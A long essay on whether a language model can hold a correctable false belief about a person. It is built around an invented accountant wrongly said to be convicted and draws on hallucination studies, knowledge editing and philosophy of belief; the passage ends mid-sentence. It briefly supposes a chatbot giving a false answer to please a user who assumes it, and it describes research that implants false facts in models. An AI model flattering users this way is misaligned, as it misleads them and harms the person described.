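# What it would mean for a language model to hold a correctable belief about a person

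## A false claim about a person and three ways to describe it

Large language models, the text-producing programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes give false answers, which researchers usually call hallucinations. When a false answer concerns a living person, that person may want the company behind the chatbot to correct it, but it is not obvious what there is to correct. Some researchers speak of a model's beliefs and try to change them, while others think the word "belief" does not properly apply to a machine that predicts text.

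In an invented case, Mara Lindqvist is an accountant who gave evidence for the prosecution in a 2019 fraud trial that ended in someone else's conviction. A user asks a chatbot about her, and it answers that the court convicted Lindqvist. The user would see the same sentence whether the model was trained on a badly written news report or no text contained the claim and her name simply occurred close enough to the word "fraud".

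### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a number attached, called a weight. The weights and the wiring together determine how the network turns any input into an output. Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that training adjusts the weights little by little until the network does its task well.

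That task is at first only prediction. The network receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next:

$$P(\text{token}_i \mid \text{token}_1, \dots, \text{token}_{i-1})$$

To write an answer, the program picks a token, appends it and runs the network again on the longer text. It can always take the most probable token, or it can draw one at random according to the probabilities, which is called sampling. Suppose that, at the decisive point in a sentence about Lindqvist, "convicted" has a probability of 0.6 and "witness" has a probability of 0.3. Sampling will then produce the false claim in some conversations and not in others, although the weights are the same in all of them. The answer also depends on the prompt, which is all the text the model receives before it answers, including text the user never sees.

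Companies train a chatbot's model in two stages. Pretraining on trillions of words produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Posttraining then adjusts the weights using example conversations and people's rankings of answers. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe the result as a character in *The Persona Selection Model*. On their account, pretraining leaves a network able to simulate many personas, and posttraining refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the persona the chatbot speaks as. They are unsure how complete this account is.

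Neither pretraining nor posttraining guarantees that a model will be right about an obscure accountant. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) showed that pretraining produces errors even when every training document is correct. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, a base model's expected error rate is at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. A person's part in a little-reported trial is plausibly the same sort of fact. Posttraining could in principle teach the model to admit ignorance, but most tests that developers optimize for give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so guessing raises the model's expected score.

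The user also deals with a product, and the model is one part of it. The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) lists the other usual parts: an interface, filters on inputs and outputs, and often a database or web search that adds material to the user's question before the model processes it. The product also gives the model hidden instructions. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the Claude apps put such instructions at the start of every conversation, and updates to them do not apply to developers who reach the model through its programming interface.

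Hidden instructions can supply a fact about a person. The software developer Simon Willison noted in April 2026 that the instructions for Claude 4.6 stated who the president of the United States was, because without that line the model would generate text denying that Donald Trump held the office. Anthropic dropped the line for Claude 4.7, which had more recent training data. The false claim about Lindqvist could also come from a web page that the search function retrieved, in which case changing the weights would not fix the source of the error. An output filter (software around the model that blocks or replaces text) could hide the claim while the model kept producing it.

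### Stored fact, disposition, prompt-dependent output

Suppose the claim does come from the model itself. One way to describe this is to say that the model has a stored fact, meaning a lasting internal state that carries the claim about Lindqvist's conviction and that the model uses whenever the claim is relevant. Millière and Buckner similarly count an internal state as a representation only if it carries information and the system uses that information in its further processing. If a researcher could read the claim from the network's activity, but that activity had no influence on any answer, the model would contain a trace of the claim but not a stored fact in this sense.

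One can also describe a disposition, which is a stable tendency to speak, infer and act as if Lindqvist had a conviction, across many situations. This description makes no claim about the model's internals. Smolin and Wilder (2026) give it some support in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They inferred underlying beliefs from models' outputs and tested how well those beliefs predicted the outputs. Prediction generally worked better for more capable models, and they conclude that belief is a useful description of highly capable ones. Philosophical theories differ on whether being usefully described as having a belief is enough to have one.

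The claim may instead be a prompt-dependent output, which a particular wording or setting produces without any underlying stable state or tendency. In that case, if the question were worded slightly differently, the model would call Lindqvist a witness or the judge.

These descriptions can be combined. A stored state may underlie a disposition, and a disposition may hold only in some settings. For example, in *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a model on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law (the true law is an inverse square). The model used the false law to solve physics problems but identified it as an error when asked to critique a text that contained it. There is probably no exact point at which a tendency becomes narrow enough that "prompt-dependent" describes it better.

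The choice of description affects what Lindqvist can demand. The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information argued that models store no personal data, and that the European right to rectification therefore covers only a system's input and output. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that some models are themselves personal data, with rights of access and rectification attached. The choice also affects whether a remedy would last. Blocking answers about a person does not change whatever in the model produces the claim, and blocking was all that OpenAI offered one complainant, according to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024).

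### What each description predicts

| Test | Stored fact | Disposition | Prompt-dependent output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrased questions | Same claim, provided the wording still leads to the stored state | Same claim across most wordings | The claim comes and goes with the wording |
| Repeated sampling of one question | Same claim nearly every time | Same claim nearly every time | Varying answers, or a steady answer that holds for this wording only |
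| A changed persona | The state remains, even if the new character denies the claim | The claim persists, unless the tendency belongs to the Assistant alone | The claim may change or vanish |
| The reverse question: "who was convicted in the 2019 trial?" | "Lindqvist", if one state serves both directions | "Lindqvist", if the tendency is broad enough | No particular reason to expect her name |
| A task that uses the claim unasked, such as ranking candidates for a charity's treasurer | Lindqvist drops down the list | Lindqvist drops down the list, if the tendency extends to such tasks | No effect, unless the prompt brings up the trial |
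| A correction made in one place | A change to the stored state reaches everything that draws on it; a correction in the prompt leaves the state as it was | The correction may hold in one setting while the tendency survives in others | The correction helps with that prompt and need not help with the next |

Rephrasing a question and sampling answers to it repeatedly are different tests, but both bear on whether an error is consistent or an invention that changes with each sample. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, used "confabulation" only for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that an irrelevant detail such as the random seed can change them. They excluded answers that are consistently wrong because the training text was wrong. Kalai and colleagues give an example of the arbitrary kind. They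 asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, to be given only if known, and three attempts produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. His birthday is in the autumn. Correcting the model here would mean supplying the missing date, because there is no particular false one to replace.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines the consistent kind of error precisely. The paper compares the answer a model gives when it always picks the most probable token with fifteen more answers sampled at random, and counts an error as self-consistent only if all sixteen mean the same thing. In the Qwen and Llama families, errors that varied between answers became much rarer as the models grew, while self-consistent errors held steady or rose slightly. If Lindqvist's problem is a self-consistent error, a larger model may not fix it.

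But this test keeps the wording of the question fixed. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, varied the prompt, for example by shuffling multiple-choice options. On a set of medical questions, changing the prompt format hardly affected overall accuracy, but models changed their answers to more than half of the questions. In one example, two versions of the same Llama model made the same mistake about a pregnant patient's treatment. When the researchers shuffled the options, the base version switched between answers, while the posttrained version chose the same wrong drug each time. So a model could give sixteen identical false answers about Lindqvist to one wording and a different account of her to the next. Sixteen identical answers make sampling chance an unlikely explanation, but they do not yet establish that the model has a stored fact or a disposition.

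A change of persona is harder to interpret. *The Persona Selection Model* reports that training a model to use archaic names for birds also led it to state that the United States has 38 states. Marks and colleagues explain this as a change in the character, with the training making it more likely that the Assistant was a person living in the nineteenth century. If so, the model may still have the modern number. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that researchers have found different behaviour under different personas. If a persona denies that Lindqvist has a conviction, the denial may therefore be better evidence about the character than about what the weights contain.

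Language models that have learned that the court convicted Lindqvist often can't name her when asked whom it convicted, as a person could, so this reverse question may not be the cleaner test it seems. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, trained models on statements in one direction ("Daphne Barrington is the director of this film") and asked for the other ("who directed this film?"). Ordinary next-word training gave almost no correct answers. Two methods that train the model to fill in hidden parts of a sentence gave 86% and 45% correct answers on a set of fictional celebrities, but both fell to zero when the training never required the model to predict the name.

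In the models that had succeeded, the internal states for a fact and for its reverse lay far apart, and a simple classifier could not reliably distinguish such pairs from other pairs of facts. Coda-Forno and colleagues take this as a sign that the model stores the two directions as separate entries, though their test would miss a more complicated link, and the models were small. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) adds that the failure largely disappears when the training text states facts in both orders.

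This weakens the reverse question as a test. If a model learned the claim about Lindqvist from sentences that begin with her name, it might repeat the claim consistently and still not name her when a user asks about the trial. That would suggest the model doesn't use a single stored fact to answer every question, but it could still have stored the claim. A correction could then fix only the answer about Lindqvist or only the answer about the trial.

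Tasks in which the model might use the claim without being asked about it probably matter most in practice, because the person concerned may never see the result. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on the false claim that cakes normally bake at 450°F, then asked it, for example, to write code for a smart oven, to see which temperature it used. For Lindqvist, the equivalent is a charity asking the model to rank possible treasurers. A low ranking would be evidence that the claim affected the result. A normal ranking would be weaker evidence that it didn't, since criminal records might not affect the model's rankings in such tasks anyway.

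A correction in one place is easiest to make in the prompt, but it may be least secure there. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a method that trains models to treat whatever facts the prompt supplies as true. This worked better than just prompting the original model, but over several turns of push-back the models gave up those facts more readily than facts on which they had been trained directly. The experiment used false facts. If true ones behave the same way, a model told in the prompt that Lindqvist was only a witness might give up that correction when a user keeps disputing it.

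### Targeted correction and its two failures

A targeted correction is meant to replace one false claim about one person and change nothing else. Here, it would replace the claim that Lindqvist was convicted with the claim that she appeared as a prosecution witness. Generalization is the spread of the correction to rephrased questions and to the consequences and uses of the corrected claim. Spillover is unwanted change to claims the correction should have left alone. A correction can fail through too little generalization, too much spillover, or both.

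Knowledge-editing researchers, who change a chosen fact in a trained model without retraining it from scratch, measure both failures. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) sets out the standard measures: efficacy (the model gives the new answer to the original question), generalization (it gives the new answer to paraphrases) and specificity (it keeps its answers to questions outside the edit). This sense of generalization is narrower than the one defined above, since a model can give the new answer to every paraphrase and still get the consequences wrong.

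The RippleEdits tests cover some of the consequences. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) illustrates them with the musician Prince. After an edit gives Prince a different sibling, the model should give the new sibling's profession when asked what Prince's sibling does. It should also name the new sibling when asked for the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records, because Prince is the founder. The edit should still hold when a question uses another name for Prince, and it should not change unrelated facts about him.

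For Lindqvist, the correction should change the model's answers to questions about her criminal record, the sentence she supposedly served and her fitness to be a treasurer, including questions that identify her by her firm instead of her name. It should not change what the model says about her profession, the guilt of the person the court did convict, or any other Mara Lindqvist. Questions about the trial need the most care. She did take part in it, so a corrected model that denied any connection between her and the trial would be making a new false claim.

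## What philosophical accounts of belief require of a language model

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers use "belief" for whatever a person takes to be the case, such as that a coffee mug is on the desk, even when the person isn't thinking about it. A chatbot could therefore believe that the court convicted Mara Lindqvist without having weighed the evidence against her. Philosophers disagree about what must be true of a person or machine for it to take something to be the case.

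### Belief as an internal state

Representationalists such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske think that a system believes that p only if it has an internal state that represents p and has the right effects on the rest of its thinking (summarised in Goldstein and Levinstein, *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, 2026).

The causal role matters because a state's content alone doesn't make it a belief. A person can believe, doubt or hope that it will rain. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), who defend representationalism in *Against dispositionalism*, explain this by saying that the person stands in different relations to the same mental representation. A language model might have an internal state with the content "the court convicted Lindqvist" while it writes a novel in which she goes to prison, or while it explains to a user why the claim is false. For a state with that content to be a belief, it would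 also have to do what beliefs do, such as influence the model's answers and inferences about the real Lindqvist.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thinks this picture is too simple. *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief* (Schwitzgebel, 2025) describes a strong version of it, in which a person who believes something has a representation with exactly that content in their mind. Apart from rare borderline cases, the representation is either present or absent. Such representations produce inferences and rational actions by interacting with one another and with desires. On each occasion, particular representations produce the inference or action, and others with slightly different contents do not.

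Schwitzgebel gives the example of Cynthia, who believes that there are four bottles of Lucky Lager in her refrigerator door. She presumably also believes that there are fewer than five, fewer than a hundred and fewer than a million, and she can hardly have a separate representation for each. Representationalists usually reply that she stores a few core beliefs and can quickly derive the others, which they call tacit. Schwitzgebel answers that nobody has evidence for a sharp line between core and tacit beliefs, and he doubts that existing methods could find one. The quick derivation test also counts too much as belief. Anyone who knows the rule about adding up digits can quickly work out that 112 is not divisible by 3, but most people did not believe this before they did the sum.

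Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum treat whether a belief is stored or derived as an empirical question. Other things being equal, inferring something takes longer than retrieving it from memory, so people who have stored the number of planets should be faster to agree that there are eight than that there are fewer than 127.

Whether a claim is stored or derived matters for correction. A model that attributes a conviction to Lindqvist will probably also say that she has a criminal record and would make a risky treasurer. If it stores the conviction and derives the rest, correcting the conviction should change the other claims too. If it has separately stored "Lindqvist has a criminal record", perhaps because a second article said so, it may still make that claim after the correction. Response times would not help much in telling these cases apart, because a standard language model puts every token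 through the same number of layers. But researchers can trace the steps of a computation. Goldstein and Levinstein describe how Lindsey and colleagues did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that it answered some questions by combining separately stored facts. So a language model does seem to derive one claim from others at least some of the time.

### Belief as a pattern of tendencies

Dispositionalists hold that to believe something is to have the right tendencies, whatever produces them. Ruth Barcan Marcus defended a version on which an agent believes that p if it tends to behave as if p were true. Robert Stalnaker held that someone who believes that p tends to act in ways that would satisfy their desires if p and their other beliefs were true. Suppose a chatbot aims to find an honest treasurer for a charity. By Stalnaker's definition, it believes that Lindqvist was convicted if it tends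 to rank candidates in a way that would serve this aim if she had been convicted.

Schwitzgebel (2022), in *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism*, counts tendencies to act, draw conclusions and have certain experiences as part of belief. Someone who believes there is beer in the fridge will go there when they want one, conclude that there is beer in the house, and feel surprised if the fridge is empty. These tendencies hold only when other things are equal, so a person who lies about the beer can still believe it is there.

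A language model that feels nothing would lack the tendencies to have experiences. In *Superficialism about Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, Schwitzgebel expects that people will find it practical to credit some AI systems with "belief*", his term for belief without any commitment to a conscious aspect. Belief* is enough to raise Lindqvist's problem, since a low ranking loses her the post whether or not the model felt anything about her.

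A subject can also only partly fit the pattern of a believer. In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, Schwitzgebel calls these in-between cases, where it is not quite right to say either that the person has the belief or that they lack it. His examples in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* include people who sincerely say that all races are intellectually equal but tend to act as if they were not.

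A partly corrected language model could easily be such a case. After a correction, the model might call Lindqvist a witness whenever a user asks about her, but still put her at the bottom of the list of treasurers because of fraud. On Schwitzgebel's view, once those tendencies are fully described, there is no further question about what the model really believes. He treats gradual change the same way, and *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* (Schwitzgebel, 2023) lists it among the things that representationalists have trouble modelling. Because training changes the weights in small steps, a model moving from "convicted" to "witness" may for a time be in a state that neither word describes well.

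Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum hold that people store beliefs in separate fragments, which can contradict one another. For example, the philosopher David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, that a nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also distinguish a belief that someone has lost from one that is still stored but has become harder to reach, or that only some mental processes can reach.

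Both ideas apply to the partly corrected model. It may have stored the claim that Lindqvist was a witness alongside the old claim, with different tasks drawing on each. The developer then needs to remove the old claim or get the ranking task to use the new one. Or the model may have learned only a narrow habit of writing "witness" in reply to direct questions, which a ranking task couldn't use. It would then not yet have learned the new claim in any useful sense. A developer who has only a description of the model's current tendencies might not be able to tell which case it is, so the representationalist account seems to me to have a real advantage for anyone who has to make the repair.

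### Belief as the best explanation of behaviour

Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson are the best-known interpretationists. On their view, beliefs and desires serve to explain behaviour, and a system has them if its behaviour is complex enough that they explain it best. Smolin and Wilder do something similar when they use inferred beliefs to predict models' outputs. Goldstein and Levinstein emphasise that beliefs and desires are attributed together. The system's desires are the goals that its actions promote, and its beliefs are whatever would have to be true for its actions to promote those goals.

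This makes a single answer hard to interpret. If a user asks why the court convicted Lindqvist and the model gives a reason, the model may believe that Lindqvist was convicted and aim to inform the user, or it may have no such belief and aim to please a user who assumes it. To tell which, an interpreter would need to look at other conversations, including some in which the user clearly expects to hear that Lindqvist was a witness.

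Interpreters also need some rule about error. Davidson's principle of charity is to start by assuming that most of what the subject believes is true. Lewis's version, as Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) note in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, instead allows for errors that the interpreter would have made with the same evidence and training. Under Lewis's version, it therefore matters where the model got the claim about Lindqvist. If the model learned it from a badly written news report, a human reader might have made the same mistake, so it is reasonable to attribute a false belief to the model. If her name only appeared near the word "fraud", the evidence gave no reader a reason to believe she had been convicted, and a guess explains the model's answer at least as well as a false belief does.

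### Schwitzgebel's dilemma and access to a model's internals

Representationalists do not think that beliefs are literally written down in the brain, so they have to explain what it means to store a representation. Schwitzgebel argues that they face a dilemma. If they say that a system stores a claim whenever it has the tendencies of someone who believes it, they agree with the dispositionalist and are only using misleading language. If they say that storage requires a particular architecture, then the more specific the requirement, the greater the risk that research will show it to be false.

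We learn almost nothing about a language model by applying the loose notion. The weights affect every answer, so a claim would be "in the weights" in some sense even if the model stated it only in response to one odd wording. The strict notion is risky for the reason Schwitzgebel gives. Coda-Forno and colleagues' evidence that models store a fact and its reverse separately already counts against the expectation of one sentence-like record per fact.

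An intermediate position is that a single lasting state is a common cause of many of the model's tendencies concerning Lindqvist. This position leaves open where the state is and whether it resembles a sentence. It is stronger than the loose notion, because training could give a model all the tendencies of a believer by instilling each one separately. It is also testable, at least in principle, because researchers can change the state and see which tendencies change with it.

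Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's main argument for stored states is that such states explain why tendencies exist. A fragile glass breaks only when something hits it, and they argue that a tendency to act likewise produces an action only when a mental event sets it off. The natural candidate for that event, in their view, is the activation of a representation. In their card-sorting example, people who have to pick out spades and clubs are faster and make fewer errors than people who have to pick out the cards that are neither diamonds nor hearts, although these are the same cards. The form in which people represent the task explains this difference, whereas a dispositionalist who says that the two groups have different tendencies only restates it.

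The argument has some force in Lindqvist's case. If a model says that the court convicted her, infers that she has a criminal record and ranks her last as a treasurer, it would be surprising if these responses were unconnected. A stored state is a good explanation, but the model might also have learned each response from separate passages in its training text. Schwitzgebel grants that the dispute may be minor for people, because the internal state and the tendencies normally occur together, but they may not in a language model. Slocum and colleagues' model used the false law of gravity in calculations but, in a critique, identified it as an error, so it had some of a believer's tendencies without others.

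Researchers' ability to look inside the model does not answer Schwitzgebel's other argument for dispositionalism, which concerns what belief is. He imagines aliens who act, reason and feel exactly as believers do, and thinks people should credit them with beliefs whatever their internal architecture. Someone who accepts this will not give up dispositionalism because a network turns out to have an internal state that fits the representationalist account. In a comment under his 2022 essay, Schwitzgebel concedes that if the representationalists' architecture turned out to be exactly right, there would be stronger scientific reasons to use the word "belief" in their way.

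Access to a model's internals changes the evidence available about its beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein note that the usual ways of measuring a person's beliefs work badly on a language model. An experimenter can offer someone a dollar if P is true or a dollar if Q is true, and see which bet they prefer. A model cannot receive the dollar, and it is unclear that it would care about money if it could. But researchers can read all of a model's weights and activations (the temporary values that the network computes as it processes a text), alter them precisely, and start every trial from the same state. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore recommend looking for beliefs inside the model, while accepting that many theories of belief do not require anything in particular to be inside it.

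Part of their case is now out of date. In 2024 they wrote that models do not engage in long-term planning. Two years later, Goldstein and Levinstein described agents that divide a programming task into parts, write and debug code across many files, and try again when a plan fails. So researchers now have much more behaviour to interpret, though they still have far better access to a model's internals than to a person's.

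### Four criteria, applied to Lindqvist

Herrmann and Levinstein propose that an internal representation of truth is belief-like to the extent that it meets four criteria: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They use "representation of truth" to mean a mechanism by which the model marks claims as true or false, or as more or less likely, and relies on those marks when generating text. Researchers need a decoder to read the marks, such as a truth probe (a simple classifier trained on the model's activations).

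Accuracy requires that the decoded marks be mostly right on questions where the model ought to know the answer. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language, where the interpreter starts with simple questions, such as whether there are chairs in the room, before topics such as monetary policy. Since accuracy is a standard for the whole set of representations, a model can meet it and still have a false belief about one accountant. A researcher would need that accuracy elsewhere to identify the false belief. If a decoder is right about thousands of well-documented claims and then reads "the court convicted Lindqvist" as marked true, that is some evidence that the model takes the claim to be true.

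It is limited evidence, because other properties correlate with truth on any practical set of test questions. Herrmann and Levinstein's examples include being easy to verify online and being believed by most Westerners. In Lindqvist's case, I would worry that the decoder responds to how often a name appears near the word "fraud". To rule this out, the test questions would have to include witnesses, judges and lawyers from other fraud trials, whose names appear near the word although they were not convicted.

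Coherence requires the marks to be consistent with one another. If they are probabilities, they should at least roughly obey the laws of probability. Let C be the claim that the court convicted Lindqvist and A the claim that she is an accountant. Then

$$P(C) + P(\text{not } C) = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad P(A \text{ and } C) \le P(C).$$

If a decoder gave 0.9 for C and 0.8 for its negation, it would be hard to say what the model believed. The decoder's value for C should also stay about the same when "convicted" is replaced with "found guilty". These conditions are harder to meet than they look. Levinstein and Herrmann found in earlier work that some truth probes failed once the test included negated sentences.

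A coherence test does not separate true beliefs from false ones, because a model with a consistent false story about Lindqvist would pass. The test is more useful after a correction. If the model now marks "Lindqvist appeared as a witness" as true but still marks "Lindqvist served a sentence for fraud" as true, the correction has probably only partly worked. These two claims do not strictly contradict each other, since a convicted person can also give evidence, so a tester would need to compare the second claim with an explicit denial of the conviction.

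Uniformity requires the same decoding method to work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the properties of people. This matters a great deal for a claim about one person, because researchers can't train a decoder on a single claim. They would have to develop it on other subjects and then trust it on Lindqvist. Herrmann and Levinstein cite weak evidence against uniformity from Marks and Tegmark (2023), who found that the pattern separating true from false could differ even between affirmative and negative statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein call the criterion pragmatic, since a model without a uniform representation might still track truth piecemeal, but people would find it difficult to read off its beliefs.

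The use requirement is that the model tends to rely on the internal state when it produces text. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that advises someone to take an umbrella to keep dry. Researchers then push the model's internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. If the model now recommends a newspaper instead, this is evidence that it was relying on that state. In Lindqvist's case, researchers would push the state for "the court convicted Lindqvist" towards false and check whether the model stops inferring a criminal record and moves her up the list of treasurers.

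Use is probably the most important criterion for Lindqvist, but it is difficult to test. Herrmann and Levinstein note that no one has a good overall understanding of how a model turns its representations into text. True beliefs help both liars and honest speakers, who will say different things. If Lindqvist's ranking did not change, the model might not have been using the state, or it might have had other reasons to rank her low.

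### Representations without settled dispositions

Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether any language model meets their criteria. Goldstein and Levinstein ask the broader question of whether models have beliefs and desires. They conclude that models have robust internal representations of the world, but that it remains an open question whether models have robust dispositions to act.

They review several philosophical theories of representation and argue that models satisfy the main conditions. Their central example is a network that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Separate classifiers could read the state of each of the 64 squares from the network's activations with an error rate of 1.7%. When the researchers altered those activations, the network's choice of moves changed to suit the altered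 board, which suggests that it had been using them to choose moves. Some of the evidence is less clear, since Lin and colleagues found signs that such a network chooses its moves by a large collection of narrow rules.

I find the general conclusion convincing, but it does not show that a language model has a representation of Lindqvist's conviction. The Othello network needed the state of the board for every move it predicted, whereas a language model may have needed a fact about Lindqvist for only a handful of sentences in its training.

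The evidence on action is more mixed. Goldstein and Levinstein think it natural to describe a coding agent as having beliefs about the code and a desire to meet the user's specification. But the user sets the agent's goals, and each new session begins without memory of the last. They also cite Millière's argument that current training methods produce shallow tendencies that vary with the prompt. Their main worry is that if a small change in the question can make a model behave very differently, it is hard to see the model as pursuing one goal based on one set of beliefs. They raise the same difficulty for representationalists, since a state that does not consistently guide behaviour may not play the role of a belief.

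### Role play and meaning

Murray Shanahan wrote in 2022 that a bare language model does not really know anything, because at a fundamental level all it does is predict sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with how it reaches that goal. Natural selection favoured people who reproduced, and people track the truth about some things because doing so helped them reproduce. A network could likewise track the truth as a means of predicting text. This reply shows that prediction and belief are compatible, but leaves open whether any particular model has beliefs.

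*Role play with large language models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) instead describes a chatbot as playing a character. On this view, talk about what the chatbot believes is best understood as talk about the character. An actor who plays a judge and pronounces Lindqvist guilty need not believe that she is. This account fits well with a false claim that the model makes in some settings but not others. It is less satisfying if the model makes the same false claim about Lindqvist in every role, including roles that give it no reason to. The claim would then have a source common to all the characters, and the role-play account would be incomplete without a description of that source.

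Another sceptical argument is that a model's words have no meaning, because a system that has received only text cannot connect words to things. Bender and Koller (2020) imagine a very intelligent octopus that taps a cable between two islands and learns to imitate the islanders' messages. When an islander describes a new catapult, they argue, the octopus cannot know what the message is about. Goldstein and Levinstein are unsure what the octopus can represent, but they do not think its lack of direct contact with things settles the question. Cats cause people to write about cats, and this text shapes the model, so a causal chain connects cats to the network. Many current models also process images.

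Whether a model's output has meaning is a separate question from whether the model has beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that a person who reads French aloud phonetically has beliefs, but it is debatable whether the French sentences mean anything when that person says them. Mandelkern and Linzen have suggested that a model's words could have meaning through its place in a linguistic community, even if it has no psychology. A charity that reads "the court convicted Lindqvist" will understand the sentence whether or not the model believes it. If the sceptics are right that models have no beliefs, Lindqvist still has a complaint, but it is about a text and the system that keeps producing it.

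### Who would hold the belief

So far "the model" has meant whatever might hold the belief, but that could be several things. Goldstein and Levinstein tend to connect questions about representation with the language model itself and questions about action with the chatbot that a company builds on it. They also apply philosophers' distinction between dispositional beliefs, which a person has even when asleep, and occurrent beliefs, which are active at a given moment. In a language model, the weights would store dispositional representations, and the activations that a prompt produces would be occurrent ones.

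If the weights hold the belief about Lindqvist, it exists even when nobody is using the chatbot, and arguing with the chatbot does not change it. The belief might instead belong to a single conversation. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest, as one possible response to instability, that each session produces a new agent with its own beliefs and desires, so that one agent might want to win at chess and another to write a poem. A user who tells the chatbot that Lindqvist was only a witness might then change the belief of the agent in that conversation, but the correction would not carry over to the agent the next user talks to.

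That may describe goals well, since users mostly set them afresh each time. But it doesn't explain why so many separate agents would make the same false claim about an obscure person across thousands of conversations. The cause must be something they share, such as the weights, the hidden instructions or a web page that the search function keeps retrieving.

The remaining candidate for the believer is a persona. Marks and colleagues propose that posttraining refines one character, the Assistant, out of the many a model can play. If so, the false claim could belong to the Assistant alone or to nearly every character. Unlike the belief of a single session, the Assistant's belief would last across conversations, but further training that changed the Assistant might remove it while other characters kept repeating the claim. I see no need to choose one believer for all purposes. A complaint about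 a chatbot's answers mainly concerns the Assistant, while a company that builds a different product on the same weights has reason to ask about the weights.

### What would count as a successful correction

For a representationalist, the correction succeeds if the state that carried the false claim no longer functions as a belief and a state with the right content does. If the model has only learned not to say that the court convicted Lindqvist, the old belief is less accessible but still there. A researcher might check for this using Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria. The decoder that worked on other subjects should now show that the model represents the conviction as false, related claims should be consistent with this, and the model should use the new value in tasks such as ranking treasurers.

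A dispositionalist would ask whether the model now has the tendencies of someone who believes Lindqvist was a witness. It should say that she was one, draw the right conclusions from that, and treat her accordingly even when nobody has mentioned the trial. On this view, a correction can succeed to a greater or lesser degree, and what happened inside the network does not matter. If a developer suppressed the old claim so that it never again affected the model's behavior in any situation that could reasonably arise, the dispositionalist would count the belief as gone.

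For an interpretationist, the correction succeeds when the best overall explanation of the model's behaviour no longer includes the belief that she was convicted. If the model tells users she was a witness but still marks her down for fraud, the correction may have failed, because one plausible explanation is that the model still believes she was convicted. On the role-play account, there may be no belief to correct, and the practical aim would be to stop the characters the model plays for users from making the claim.

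Lindqvist could reasonably accept the dispositional standard, since the harm to her comes from answers and rankings. She would still have reason to care about a state that remains in the weights, because she cannot test every situation in advance, and later training or an unusual prompt might bring the claim back.

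## What correcting a belief about a particular person would involve

To correct a model's claims about Mara Lindqvist, a developer needs a way to tell which claims are about her. Searching for her name is not enough, because other people may share it and text can refer to her without using it.

### What makes a claim about Lindqvist

On the descriptive account of names, a name refers to whoever fits the information the speaker associates with it. Saul Kripke attacked this account in *Naming and Necessity*. He proposed that somebody first gives a person a name, other people pick it up, and later uses refer to that person because a causal chain connects them to the original naming. On this causal-historical account, a speaker can refer to someone even if all the speaker's information about them is wrong.

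In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) imagine a student, Luke, who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which says that he proved that arithmetic is incomplete. Gödel actually proved this. When Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano, even though his only substantive belief about Peano is true of Gödel.

Lindqvist's complaint depends on something like Kripke's account. Suppose a model associates her name only with being the person the court convicted in the 2019 trial. On the descriptive account, "Mara Lindqvist" in the model's answers would refer to the person the court actually convicted. The model's claim would then be true but not about her.

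Kripke was writing about people, but Mandelkern and Linzen extend his account to language models. If a model belongs to the community that uses the name "Peano", its uses of the name also refer to Peano, whatever information it has about him. They leave open whether models belong to such communities. Membership may require an intention to use words as the community does, though perhaps only the implicit kind that a small child has. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that Kripke's examples do not show that reference is possible without intentions, because a speaker can intend to refer to someone while knowing nothing about them.

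A model might not need intentions of its own to refer to someone. A photocopy of a biography of Shakespeare refers to him, although the photocopier has no beliefs about him. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, argue that a model's text can inherit its meaning from the training text in a similar way, even when the sentences are new. This would explain how a model could use the name "Mara Lindqvist" to refer to her, but not how it could refer to someone by a name it invented. Lederman and Mahowald asked ChatGPT to choose a historical figure, make up an unrelated name for them and give true facts about them. It described a "Marion Starlight", who helped lead the French Revolution, sat on the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. This is apparently Robespierre, but the name can't have inherited that reference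 from earlier text if nobody had used it for him before.

Lederman and Mahowald consider whether the reference could come from the people around the model, and find a difficulty with each candidate:

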